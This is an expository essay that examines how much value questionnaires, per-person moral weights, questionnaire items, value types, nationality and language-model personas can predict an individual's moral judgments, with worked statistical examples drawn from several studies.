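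A profile that recorded how much weight someone gives to authority could help predict their judgment of figures like Reagan. It would help less with Mother Teresa, whom both sides admired. Like the London experiments, this study compares political groups, so it cannot show how well one person's scores predict that person's judgments.

### One person's priorities in a situation

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison within individuals. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 people (924 in its tables) in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in the 21-item PVQ and then answered about 13 questions each on topics such as family, work and law. They chose their own questions, but could only use ones they rated as realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere.

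For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a short list, added any that were missing, ranked them and wrote an answer. They did this twice, once for what their community expects and once for their own view. One participant in Singapore, asked whether a person should stay in the background, ranked modesty and restraint first for the community. Their own ranking put rewarding competence and achievement first and left modesty out.

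To compare these rankings with the questionnaire, Yao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. They then checked whether the value a participant ranked first in a situation also scored higher on that participant's PVQ than the others chosen for that situation. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random ordering.

The participants' own profiles did better than profiles from people with very different values, so the questionnaire contains some information about priorities in concrete situations, but very little. The test was also lenient in one way, because participants had already selected the relevant values and the profile only had to rank them. Anyone predicting a new judgment would first have to work out which values are relevant, and then what they require.

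Priorities also varied with the topic. Yao and colleagues calculated the average share of priority that participants gave each value. In law, rights and social justice, conformity had a larger share than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15). In personal life choices, self-direction had a much larger share than conformity (0.36 against 0.12). A single ranking of the two values would therefore be wrong for one of these topics.

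This does not prove that individuals reversed their priorities, because the list of values differed from question to question. Questions about law may have offered more options related to conformity. If so, people's underlying priorities could have stayed the same while the topic changed which values were relevant, though a fixed profile would not capture the change in either case.

### What could depress the figure

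The 53% may understate how well general values predict priorities in a situation. One likely reason is that scores from the 21-item PVQ are rough, and the difference between two such scores is usually even less reliable.

The language model may also have misclassified some values, since it had to assign each to a single Schwartz value. One of the fifty most common labels in the master list was "balancing personal autonomy with group harmony", which combines self-direction with conformity, its opposite. Labels like this add noise whichever value the model assigns.

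Participants may sometimes have ordered their top two values almost arbitrarily. Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether participants' written answers were consistent with the values they had ranked, and it found no conflict in 95% of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the figure fell only to 85%. For most answers, the order of those two values made no visible difference.

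Language models also screened the candidate questions and kept the contested ones, for which several orderings of values seemed defensible. In the kidney allocation studies, people were least consistent when the choice was controversial, and the same may be true here. Participants had to move to a new subtopic each time, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own rankings. Still, contested questions are a reasonable test, because a profile adds little to a prediction when nearly everyone agrees.

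A rough calculation shows how much the first two problems could matter. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, 53% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If the difference between two PVQ scores has a reliability of only 0.3, a perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise the accuracy to between 55% and 56%. If classification errors had instead turned half of all the comparisons into coin flips, the accuracy on the other half would have to be 56% to give 53% overall. Correcting for both problems together would raise the accuracy to about 61%, but the profile would still put the values in the wrong order in about two cases out of five.

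Even knowing someone's priorities perfectly wouldn't be enough to predict their answer. Ana and Ben reached different verdicts from the same values, and the reverse also happens. Yao and colleagues give the example of two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore was mainly concerned with accuracy, and the one from China with public safety and social order.

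### When the situation names the value

Value scores seem to predict judgments better when someone has already identified the value at stake. In *Personal and situational values predict ethical reasoning*, Strack and Gennerich asked 132 people in Germany to imagine they had acted on one value at the expense of its opposite, for example by maintaining a tradition. Each participant read seven such descriptions, which together covered Schwartz's circle of values, and rated ten justifications for each action, including appeals to duty, personal bonds and the best outcome for everyone.

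Participants accepted justifications more readily when the action served values they held themselves. The position of their values between self-enhancement and self-transcendence explained 28% of the relevant variation, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the descriptions stayed close to the wording of Schwartz's list, and participants had rated many of the same terms just before, so some of this effect may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

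Which type of justification people preferred depended more on the situation than on their values. People leaned toward appeals to the best outcome for everyone when an action kept the social peace, and toward appeals to personal bonds when it was based on security. The situation explained 45% of the relevant variation, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The two axes of personal values explained 6% and 8%, compared with about 3% each expected by chance. These estimates are rough because there were only seven situations and two items for each type of justification.

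Strack and Gennerich also expected personal values to have an extra effect on the choice of justification when the situation called for the same values, but found no sign of it. The influences of person and situation were additive, which would make prediction easier because a developer could estimate each one separately. However, the participants knew which value each action served and were only asked to justify it. With the lie to the manager, Ana and Ben would have to work out for themselves which values were involved and whether the friend was right.

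## What a finer description of the person adds

Researchers can infer what seems to matter to each person from their judgments of many cases, instead of asking what matters to them in general. This takes more of each person's time, but the description then comes from the same kind of judgment it is supposed to predict.

### Weights fitted to one person

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools about reasoning and decisions, published a study that did this with 359 participants in the United States. According to Over and Greenberg's *Research Report*, the team started with 38 principles that might make an act wrong, such as dishonesty, illegality and disrespect for authority, and wrote 323 short scenarios. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored every scenario on every principle from 0 to 10. The team averaged the two scores when they were close, and a person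 decided the score when they were not. Each participant then rated about 130 of the scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

A separate regression for each participant turned these ratings into personal weights:

predicted rating = starting point + (weight 1 × score on principle 1) + (weight 2 × score on principle 2) + …

Suppose the friend's lie to the manager scores 7 for dishonesty and 4 for unfairness, and Ana and Ben both have a starting point of 0.5. With weights of 0.3 for dishonesty and 0.2 for unfairness, Ana's predicted rating is 0.5 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 3.4. With weights of 0.1 and 0, Ben's is 1.2.

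The team ruled out negative weights because it doubted that anyone thinks better of an act for being more dishonest or more cruel. Whenever a weight came out negative or zero, the team dropped that principle for that person and fitted the model again. It also cut the list from 38 principles to 15 dimensions, removing those that were vague, hardly improved the predictions or had a positive weight for very few people. Physical pain had few positive weights because it rarely added anything once the other principles were in the model. The remaining dimensions include dishonesty, emotional pain, impurity, loyalty, property rights and Christianity.

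With these 15 dimensions, the median R² was 0.47 and the mean 0.38 on ratings not used to fit the weights. The mean is lower because the models did much worse for some participants than for most.

### What the 0.47 counts

The 0.47 refers to differences between acts judged by one person, so it isn't directly comparable to the 11% or so that MFQ scores explain of the differences between people judging a typical loyalty vignette, even though it looks far better. Much of the variation between acts is shared across people, and a model can capture that part without any information about the individual.

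A fair baseline would be the average rating that other participants gave each scenario, adjusted for how harsh the person is in general. Over and Greenberg don't report one, but other figures from the study allow a rough comparison. In *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*, Over (2025) puts the standard deviation of people's ratings of a single scenario at about 1.2 points on average. If the scenarios' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1, the baseline would explain about as much as the median personal model. That is plausible, because the averages for dishonest acts alone run from about 0 to about 5. The personal weights might therefore add a good deal to the average opinion or almost nothing. Their clear advantage is that they can predict a person's judgment of a scenario that nobody has rated yet.

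The team also chose the 15 dimensions using the same participants it tested them on. Setting some ratings aside for testing helps guard against overfitting each person's weights, but not against choosing dimensions that happen to suit these 359 people. This probably matters much less than the missing baseline, since the team used about 47,000 ratings to choose a single list for everyone.

One scenario gives better evidence that the weights reflect differences between people. A dog dies in an accident, and its owner, who has heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. The 118 raters gave this an average of 3.3, but 26% chose 5.0 and 8% chose 0.0. The average was 4.2 among the 45 whose models had positive weights for both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 with zero weights for both. Everyone judged the same act, so shared variance can't explain the gap. If the ratings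 had a standard deviation of about 1.7, which fits the reported spread, sorting people by these two weights explains roughly a quarter of the variance in their ratings.

That is a lot for a single act, but Over and Greenberg picked the example as one of the most polarizing in the study. Some participants' ratings of the dog scenario may also have helped set their personal weights. When people disagree less, personal weights have less variation to explain. Another scenario, in which someone borrows money from a friend and lies about how soon they can repay it, also averaged 3.3, but only 8% of raters gave it either extreme rating.

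Over reports that 77% of the scenarios received ratings of both 0.0 and 5.0, but this figure probably overstates how common disagreement is. Each scenario had around 140 raters, so two careless answers could be enough to produce both extremes. In the loan scenario, one person chose 0.0 and the next lowest rating was 1.2. Over and Greenberg suggest that the 0.0 may have been an accident.

### Which principles a person uses

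Over and Greenberg conclude that people rely on different principles. More than half of the participants had eight or fewer positive weights, about 90% had ten or fewer, and nobody had more than thirteen. Even dishonesty, the most common dimension, had a weight of zero for 14% of participants. They point out that these participants may still care about honesty, because overlapping dimensions may already cover it.

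The number of positive weights is weak evidence, though, because the method would produce similar numbers by chance. Suppose someone's ratings depend on only two of the fifteen dimensions. Noise will make about half of the other thirteen estimated weights slightly positive. The method drops only the negative ones, so it will keep eight or nine dimensions for this person. If all fifteen weights were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about 70% of people would have eight or fewer positive weights, 94% would have ten or fewer, and hardly anyone would have more than thirteen.

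The weights are clearly not all due to chance. Dishonesty had a positive weight for 86% of participants, far more than the half expected by chance. Some weights also correlate with information the regression didn't use. People further to the right politically tended to have larger weights for Christianity (correlation 0.39) and smaller ones for prejudice (−0.31). But several of the eight principles listed for any one person are probably there by chance. The team could check this by fitting each person's model twice, on separate halves of their ratings, and seeing which weights recur.

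Over and Greenberg also fitted a version of the model with seven moral foundations in place of the fifteen dimensions. They compared how the weights relate to politics, but not how accurately each version predicts judgments, so the study doesn't show that fifteen dimensions predict judgments better than seven.

### Why fifteen weights need many judgments

A regression chooses the weights that best fit the ratings it has, including whatever is accidental about them. If Ana happened to be irritable when she rated two scenarios about theft, her model may conclude that she cares strongly about property. This is overfitting. It makes a model look accurate on the ratings used to build it and less accurate on new ones. The risk grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the number of ratings. For ordinary regression with scores that follow bell curves:

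squared error on new cases ≈ lowest possible squared error × (n − 1) ÷ (n − k − 2)

The table shows the expected R² on new cases when a developer estimates the weights from one person's ratings alone, where n is the number of ratings and k is the number of weights. It assumes that perfectly estimated weights would explain half of the variation in that person's ratings.

| Ratings from the person | 5 weights | 15 weights | 38 weights |
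|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | −0.12 | Cannot be estimated |
| 45 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −3.40 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 130 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

A negative R² means the model does worse than guessing the person's own average every time. With 30 ratings, a cruder description with five weights would predict Ana's judgments well, while one with fifteen would predict them worse than her average does. The longer description might eventually predict better than the shorter one, because it can describe more of what she cares about, but she would have to rate many more cases first.

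Clearer Thinking's public tool, which gives users their own weights on the fifteen dimensions, asks for at least 45 ratings. It should do better than the 0.21 in the table because it rules out negative weights, which prevents some of the worst chance errors. A developer could reduce these errors further by starting every user at the average person's weights and adjusting them only as far as that user's ratings justify. The first predictions for a new user would then be close to what most people think.

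### Single answers instead of totals

Developers can also get more detail from completed questionnaires by using the answers separately instead of averaging them. For example, Ana and Ben have the same benevolence score, but their separate answers about honesty and loyalty might help predict what they think of the lie.

Personality psychologists have tested this on a large scale. They usually describe people by the Big Five traits, divide each trait into several facets, and measure both with questionnaire items such as "Is suspicious of others' intentions". René Mõttus and colleagues argue that many items also measure something the traits and facets don't capture, which they call a nuance. Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, used 50 items to predict 40 outcomes for 8,719 people born in Britain in one week of 1958. The outcomes included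 income, health and racist attitudes, and most came from a survey about five years later. Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022), in *The finer details?*, used 60 items to predict 53 outcomes for 6,126 American adults.

| Average variance explained | Five broad traits | Fifteen facets | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeboth and Mõttus, 40 outcomes | 4.2% | Not measured | 5.5% |
| Stewart and colleagues, 53 outcomes | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |

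Items predicted 37 of the 40 British outcomes better than the broad traits did, and 51 of the 53 American outcomes better than both traits and facets did. The American percentages are higher partly because many of those outcomes were psychological, such as forgiveness and wellbeing, and people reported them in the same survey as their personality.

A model with fifty or sixty weights could easily overfit, so both teams used a form of regression that shrinks weights towards zero. They built their models on one part of the sample and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Seeboth and Mõttus then ran the same procedure on simulated data in which only the broad traits affected the outcomes. The broad traits predicted better than the items in 83% of those cases, so the method doesn't automatically favour items.

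Stewart and colleagues also removed from each item everything it shared with the facets and broad traits. What remained still explained 20.0% of the variance on average, almost as much as the full items. The items' advantage therefore comes largely from details that a total score averages away. Predictions from items were also more specific to the outcome. A model built on the broad traits to predict one outcome tended to predict many others too, which suggests it captured something general, such as a tendency to describe oneself favourably.

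Finer descriptions improve prediction, but the gains are small in absolute terms. In the British data, using traits reduced the typical error by about 2%, and using individual items reduced it by about 3%. The improvement was largest for outcomes such as education, where the variance explained rose from 13.6% to 21.2%. For racist attitudes, which are closer to a moral judgment, it rose only from 10.6% to 11.8%. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of narrow traits, or nuances, in another personality model, describes better prediction from nuances as typical but also treats the broad traits as useful summaries.

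There is less evidence on values. In the Cardiff study by Hanel and colleagues, the three items about nature predicted environmental behaviour as well as all nineteen Schwartz scores did. This fits the idea that a few well-matched questions provide most of the predictive power, but the study did not test every item against the totals.

Item-level models don't need many judgments from each user because they learn their weights from other people. Stewart and colleagues trained a typical model on about 2,000 people. By the formula above, estimating 60 weights from 2,000 people adds about 3% to the squared error, while estimating 15 weights from one person's 45 ratings adds 57%. However, an item-level model applies the same weights to everyone. If people who rate loyalty highly usually forgive a lie told for a friend, the model will predict that anyone who rates loyalty highly will forgive it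 too.

Using single items also makes a developer dependent on one questionnaire. Psychologists have no agreed list of nuances, although Stewart and colleagues think 100 to 200 might be enough. A model that relied on the European Social Survey's old item about loyalty to friends would have no input for people who filled in the new form, but a benevolence score could still be calculated for them, though its meaning would be slightly different.

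### A different list of moral concerns

A typology with better categories might predict more without having more of them. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation derives seven categories from the problems people must solve to cooperate: helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours (reciprocity), heroism, deference to superiors, dividing resources fairly, and respecting property.

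These only partly match the moral foundations, which treat family and group as one concern, loyalty, and put reciprocity and fair division together under fairness. The difference could matter for the vignette about a man who leaves the family business for its main competitor. Moral foundations theory counts this as a loyalty violation, but someone might care a great deal about family and little about groups in general. The lie to the manager is harder to place, because it could be group loyalty or, if the colleague has covered for the friend before, a returned favour.

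*Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) tested how the seven concerns relate to conservatism among 518 Americans, 552 Danes and about 350 students in the Netherlands. The table gives the average latent correlations, which are higher than those a developer would get from actual scores.

| Concern | Social conservatism | Economic conservatism |
|---|---|---|
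| Family | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Group | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reciprocity | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Heroism | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Deference | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Fairness | −0.16 | −0.58 |
| Property | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Only four of these are distinguishable from zero: family, heroism and deference with social conservatism, and fairness with economic conservatism. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had predicted a correlation of at least 0.1 in the expected direction for every concern, on every measure and in every sample. Only deference met that prediction.

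Separating family from group loyalty seems worthwhile because a single loyalty score would hide their different relationships with social conservatism. Family values still had a correlation of 0.55 with social conservatism when group loyalty was held constant, while group loyalty had almost no correlation (−0.08) when family values were held constant. Fairness and reciprocity also had different relationships with conservatism in the three main samples, but this result didn't replicate among 1,337 Reddit users, who answered a different set of items from the questionnaire.

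The individual correlations are uncertain because the statistical model fitted poorly and some of the political scales were unreliable. The study also predicts political positions, and results with the MFQ show that a score can relate to politics quite differently than to judgments of concrete acts. To show that seven cooperative concerns describe a person better than five foundations, researchers would have to give the same people both questionnaires and use each one to predict their judgments of the same acts.

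### Beliefs about who is harmed

Longer lists and personal weights both assume that people see the same case and differ in what they care about. In the Clearer Thinking study, each scenario has one set of scores for everybody. In one scenario, a devout father tells his eighteen-year-old daughter that she will shame the family if she has sex before marriage. Some participants may think mostly of the distress this causes her, while others may think he is protecting her from worse. The model can represent differences in how much weight participants give to emotional pain, but it can't represent disagreement about how much pain there is.

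Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality centres on this kind of disagreement. They argue that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as harmful, and that harm can include damage to society or to the person's own future. On this account, acts that seem merely impure strike people as wrong because they sense a victim. If the theory is right, a sanctity score partly reflects where someone sees harm, and two people who care equally about harm can still disagree because they see different victims.

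Two psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the theory in five experiments with 2,944 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first four, participants read about John or Jane, who either took precautions against the virus or ignored them, and rated how harmful and disgusting the behaviour was, then how immoral the behaviour or the person was. The researchers estimated how much of the effect of ignoring the precautions on moral judgment was due to perceived harm and how much to perceived disgust.

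In the first experiment, which asked about John's or Jane's actions, perceived harm accounted for 39% of the effect and perceived impurity for 14%. Impurity added something beyond harm in all five experiments, which is evidence against the claim that harm explains everything. But when the researchers asked separately about harm to the person, to others and to society, impurity accounted for 10% instead of 14% for judgments of actions, and 7% instead of 21% for judgments of character. Some of what looked like impurity may therefore have been harm that the first two questionnaires missed. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers collected the two sets of data about ten weeks apart.

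These shares describe the gap between two kinds of behaviour, not the differences between people's judgments of the same behaviour. The fifth experiment, in which John jogs through a somewhat crowded park with or without a mask, gives enough detail to estimate those differences. Judging from its means and correlations, perceived harm explained roughly 36% of the variation in judgments among people who had read about the same behaviour. Adding perceived impurity raised this to about 38%. Whether impurity is a separate concern therefore hardly matters for prediction if people have already been asked about harm.

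The experiment also suggests that much of the disagreement between liberals and conservatives was about how dangerous John was, which no value questionnaire measures. Leaving off the mask increased perceived harm about twice as much among liberals as among conservatives (standardised effects of 0.63 and 0.32), while the link between perceived harm and condemnation differed less (0.75 and 0.59). Impurity had the same link to condemnation in both groups, although moral foundations theory would suggest a stronger link among conservatives.

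The 36% probably overstates the influence of beliefs about harm. Participants rated harm moments before they rated immorality, and someone who already disapproves of John may call him dangerous for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

Asking about perceived harm is also an impractical way to predict a judgment, because a developer who can ask Ben how much harm the friend's lie did could ask him whether it was wrong. Beliefs that bear on many cases would be more useful to store. A belief about how easily a virus spreads outdoors applies to masks, concerts and crowded beaches, and a belief about whether fish feel pain applies to many questions about food. But Ben's judgment of the lie depends on a belief specific to that case. If he found out that two teammates had stayed late to finish the colleague's work, he might agree with Ana without changing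 his values.

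## Sorting people into types, countries and groups

A developer who can't collect dozens of ratings from every user may instead sort people into a few types, such as "traditional" or "independent", or treat everyone from one country as a single type. Everyone with the same label then gets the same prediction. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much people with the same label differ from one another.

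### What a label leaves out

The simplest way to make types is to split a score at the median. If benevolence scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the upper half is 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the average person in the lower half is equally far below it. The labels "high" and "low" keep the square of that distance:

share of variance kept by a median split = 2 ÷ π ≈ 64%

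The other 36% is variation within each half. Someone just above the median gets the same label as the most benevolent person in the sample, but a different label from someone just below it with almost the same score.

The loss is much larger for a whole profile. Splitting each of three dimensions in half produces eight types. If a profile has ten independent dimensions, these types keep 64% of the variance in three of them and none in the other seven, or 19% overall.

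| How the developer makes the types | Number of types | Variation kept in ten independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Halve one dimension | 2 | 6% |
| Halve three dimensions | 8 | 19% |
| Cut three dimensions into thirds | 27 | 24% |
| Halve all ten dimensions | 1,024 | 64% |

Sorting people into types loses less of the variance in their scores when the dimensions are correlated, because a high score on one makes a high score on another more likely. If every pair of the ten dimensions correlated at 0.3, the eight types would keep about 28% of the variance.

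Measurement error also puts people in the wrong type. If scores have a reliability of 0.57, Schwartz's average for the 21-item PVQ, about 23% of people land in the wrong half on any one dimension. With three independent dimensions, more than half would be assigned the wrong type out of eight. Continuous scores contain the same errors, but a small error changes them only slightly, while it can change the type of someone near a cutoff.

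Splitting each score into "high" and "low" loses less information about a judgment that depends on only one score than about the whole profile. If the full score explains 9% of the differences between people in that judgment, the "high" and "low" labels explain about 6%.

### Looking for natural groups

A median split puts the boundary in the middle whether or not people divide there. If there were many traditionalists, many individualists and hardly anyone in between, a boundary drawn through the gap would lose much less. Researchers look for such groups with latent class analysis, or with latent profile analysis when the data are numerical scores instead of answer categories. The groups are "latent" because nobody observes who belongs to which. The procedure has four steps:

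1. The researcher chooses a number of classes, and the software starts from a rough guess of each class's size and typical answers.
2. The software calculates each person's probability of belonging to each class, given their answers.
3. It re-estimates the sizes and typical answers, weighting each person by those probabilities, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.
4. The researcher repeats the whole procedure with more classes and checks whether the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

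The second step uses Bayes' rule:

probability of class A = (size of A × probability of the answers in A) ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

Suppose class A contains 30% of people and class B the other 70%, and Ana's answers are four times as likely in A as in B. Her probability of belonging to A is then (0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%. Researchers often assign people to their most probable class, so they would count Ana as an A despite the 37% chance that she belongs to B.

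The standard model assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a class, so any correlation between questions must come from differences between classes. If people actually vary along a continuum, the model can reproduce the resulting correlations only by dividing the continuum into classes. Finding several classes is therefore not evidence that people come in several kinds.

### Value classes in Europe

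In the most detailed work on Schwartz's values, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2013), Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt applied latent profile analysis to the centred PVQ answers of 61,299 European Social Survey respondents in 33 countries. They chose six classes because a seventh did not significantly improve the fit.

| Share of Europeans | Openness to change or conservation | Self-transcendence or self-enhancement |
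|---|---|---|
| 38% | Hardly any preference | Very weak preference for self-transcendence |
| 23% | Moderate preference for conservation | Moderate preference for self-transcendence |
| 15% | Weak preference for conservation | Strongest preference for self-transcendence |
| 10% | Moderate preference for openness | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
| 9% | Strongest preference for conservation | Strong preference for self-transcendence |
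| 5% | Moderate preference for openness | Weak preference for self-enhancement |

The largest class, which contains more than a third of Europeans, is the least informative. Its members' ratings differed from their own average by only 0.7 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in the class that most strongly preferred conservation. Magun and his co-authors think these two classes probably also differ in how they use the scale. A persona based on the largest class would give a language model very little information about the people in it.

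The classes replicate across survey rounds. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, analysed three rounds from 2008 to 2012, with 155,467 people, and found five classes in each. The answer profiles of matching classes correlated at 0.976 or higher between rounds. A strict test rejected the hypothesis that the profiles were identical, but in a sample this large even trivial differences are statistically significant. About 96% of the estimated changes in the probability of an answer between rounds were ten percentage points or less. Because each round surveyed different people, the study doesn't show that a person stays in the same class.

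The number of classes is less certain. Magun and Rudnev had earlier used a simpler clustering method to divide Europeans into four groups. The 2013 analysis had six classes, and the version that Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt published in 2016, covering 29 countries, has five. In the 2008 data, adding a fifth class improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 8,700 points, a sixth by 7,000, a seventh by 5,900 and an eighth by 4,600. If there were exactly five classes of Europeans, adding a sixth should have barely improved the fit. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that the usual fit measures kept improving as classes were added, and they chose five using a separate significance test.

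Their conclusion that the classes reflect the natural structure of European societies goes further than the evidence supports, because cutting a smooth continuum the same way three times would also produce nearly the same slices. In the 2013 analysis, the class averages also lie in two chains across the map of Schwartz's two axes. Slices of a continuum could produce this pattern, but averages alone can't show whether the classes are natural groups.

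Psychologists can test for types more directly by simulating one set of data in which people vary continuously and another with two distinct groups, then checking which one the real data resemble more. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from 183 articles, and those that favoured continuous differences outnumbered those that favoured types by five to one. Studies that made this comparison with simulated data were also 4.88 times more likely to find continuous differences than studies that didn't, so Haslam and colleagues suspect that many older reports of types are spurious. Their evidence comes mainly from research on personality and mental disorders, but unless values are an exception, the European classes are more likely to be convenient divisions of a continuum than distinct kinds of people.

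Types from small samples need even more caution. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. They summarised the results as three stances, "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (eight) and "Liberty & Accountability" (five), and compared 12 language models with these stances. The stances hardly changed when the researchers left out one person at a time, but each of these checks still used 34 of the 35 people. A new sample would be a harder test, especially for the stance that rests on five people. The researchers present the stances as a reference for this sample only, not as universal morality.

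### Countries as types

Nationality is even easier to obtain, since many services already have it. It would be a good stand-in for people's values if those values were similar within countries but different between them.

People's values mostly don't divide by country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared values in three large datasets, covering 67, 19 and 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity values showed the pattern they would expect of a shared national culture, in which people within a country agree with one another and differ from people elsewhere.

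In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used the cultural values of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared countries on dimensions such as individualism. About 80% of the variation in these values lay within countries and about 20% between them. Knowing someone's country therefore reduces the typical error in guessing their value score by about 11%.

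Other estimates are lower. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in survey answers, and a later reanalysis of his data found 1% to 7%. One likely reason is that single answers are noisier than averaged scores, and noise counts as variation within countries. At 4.2%, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in predicting their answer by only 2%.

A persona such as "a French user" is a weak description of someone's values. In the 2013 analysis, all 33 countries had members of all six classes. The largest class in France, the one that most strongly preferred self-transcendence, contained 36% of the population, so a persona based on it would misdescribe nearly two thirds of French people. The same class contained only 4% of Russians. Dividing a country into smaller groups could help, since Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within a culture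 differed nearly as much as cultures did. But each group would still contain people with different values.

Predicting a judgment from nationality through values is even harder. If country explains 20% of the variance in a value score, that score explains 9% of the variance in a judgment, and country affects the judgment only through that value, then country would explain under 2% of the variance in the judgment.

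*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) found that country accounted for about 31% of the variation in answers to a typical question about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for views of science and technology. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"*, which surveyed 8,883 people, mostly students, in 33 countries, also found larger national differences in religion and family roles than in values. A user's nationality might therefore predict their answer to a question about sex before marriage better than their value scores would.

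### A real difference that barely helps

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about a person from a fact about their group. It is easy to make because the fact about the group can be true.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared how much 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis trusted science. The Yemenis trusted it more by an average of 0.51 standard deviations, a difference far too large to be due to chance, yet the two groups' answers overlapped by 80%. If the answers follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Yemeni trusts science more than a randomly chosen American about 64% of the time. In a sample with equal numbers of each, nationality would explain about 6% of the variance in trust, and knowing it would reduce the typical error in predicting a person's trust by about 3%. A developer who assumed that an American user distrusts science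 because Americans trust it less than Yemenis on average would often be wrong.

The fallacy is less serious when groups differ more. Among the 60 countries in the study, India and Libya differed most, by 1.6 standard deviations, and their answers overlapped by 42%. By the same calculation, a random Libyan would trust science more than a random Indian about 87% of the time. For the average pair of countries, which differed by 0.31 standard deviations, the probability is 59%.

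National averages can look far more predictive than this because individual differences largely cancel out. In the 2013 European analysis, the combined share of people in two classes correlated at 0.85 with national income per person. One class had the strongest preference for self-transcendence, and the other combined self-transcendence with openness. No average value score correlated as strongly with income. The classes may therefore be a good way to compare countries, but the correlation doesn't show that a class label would predict Ana's judgments as well as her scores would.

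### When types may be enough

Types are much easier to inspect than ten continuous scores. A developer can read five or six descriptions and check whether the system gives any type of user worse answers. A type also describes a combination of values, which Rudnev and his co-authors consider a main advantage over looking at each value separately.

Types also need little data. If ratings within a type have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 25 raters are enough to estimate that type's average judgment of a new case with a typical error of 0.3 points. Eight types would need 200 raters, and later users would answer only enough questions to place them in a type. Yao and colleagues make a similar argument for cultural communities as a middle level between one standard for everyone and personalisation, which requires a lot of data from each user.

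Privacy is another reason to prefer a label. There are about 22 quadrillion ways to answer the 21 PVQ items, so a full set of answers could identify someone who appears in two datasets. A label that millions of people share reveals much less, although a rare one may still be sensitive in a small group.

Sorting people into types loses the least information about individuals when opinion is polarized. If people form two equal camps whose averages are four within-camp standard deviations apart, knowing a person's camp explains 80% of the variance, and much of the rest may be noise. But few judgments are likely to be that divided. Even in the Clearer Thinking scenario about eating a dead dog, about two thirds of the ratings fell between the two extremes. The camps also have to match the types, and people may split sharply over one issue along lines that have little to do with their general values.

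Developers who want types can avoid some of the loss by keeping each person's class probabilities instead of a single label. If members of class A rate the friend's lie 5 on average and members of class B rate it 3, labelling Ana an A gives a prediction of 5. Weighting the averages by her probabilities of 63% and 37% gives about 4.3, which reflects the uncertainty about her class.

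## Giving a language model a persona or value profile

Instead of fitting a statistical model to each user, a developer can put a description of the user in a language model's prompt and ask it to answer as that person would. The prediction can then fail in two places. The description may leave out what matters, as Ana's benevolence score leaves out how she feels about lying for a friend. Or it may include the relevant fact, and the model may ignore it or give it the wrong weight. The two losses multiply:

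share of personal differences predicted = share the description contains × share of that the model uses

If a persona captures a fifth of the lasting differences between people and the language model uses half of that information, its predictions capture a tenth. Asking the user more questions would add information to the persona, while a better or specially trained model would use more of it. Researchers can tell whether the model is missing information by fitting an ordinary regression that predicts people's real answers from the same personas. If the regression explains more than the language model does, the language model is failing to use something in the persona.

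### What a persona contains

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) applied this method to ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. Most described the raters only by demographics such as age, gender and race. A few also included attitudes or habits, such as which news sites a person used.

The regression gives each text its own level and adds the average effect of each persona variable:

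rating = level of the text + effects of the rater's characteristics + remainder

The marginal R² is the share of the total variance that the persona variables explain, and the conditional R² is the share that the persona variables and the texts explain together. For the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, these were 10.6% and 34.9%, so the texts explained 24.3%. The persona variables explained 14% of the 75.7% that the texts did not explain (0.106 ÷ 0.757).

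| Ratings | Explained by persona variables | Explained by texts | Persona variables' share of what the texts leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments (Kumar and colleagues) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 14% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US raters | 9.7% | 33.5% | 15% |
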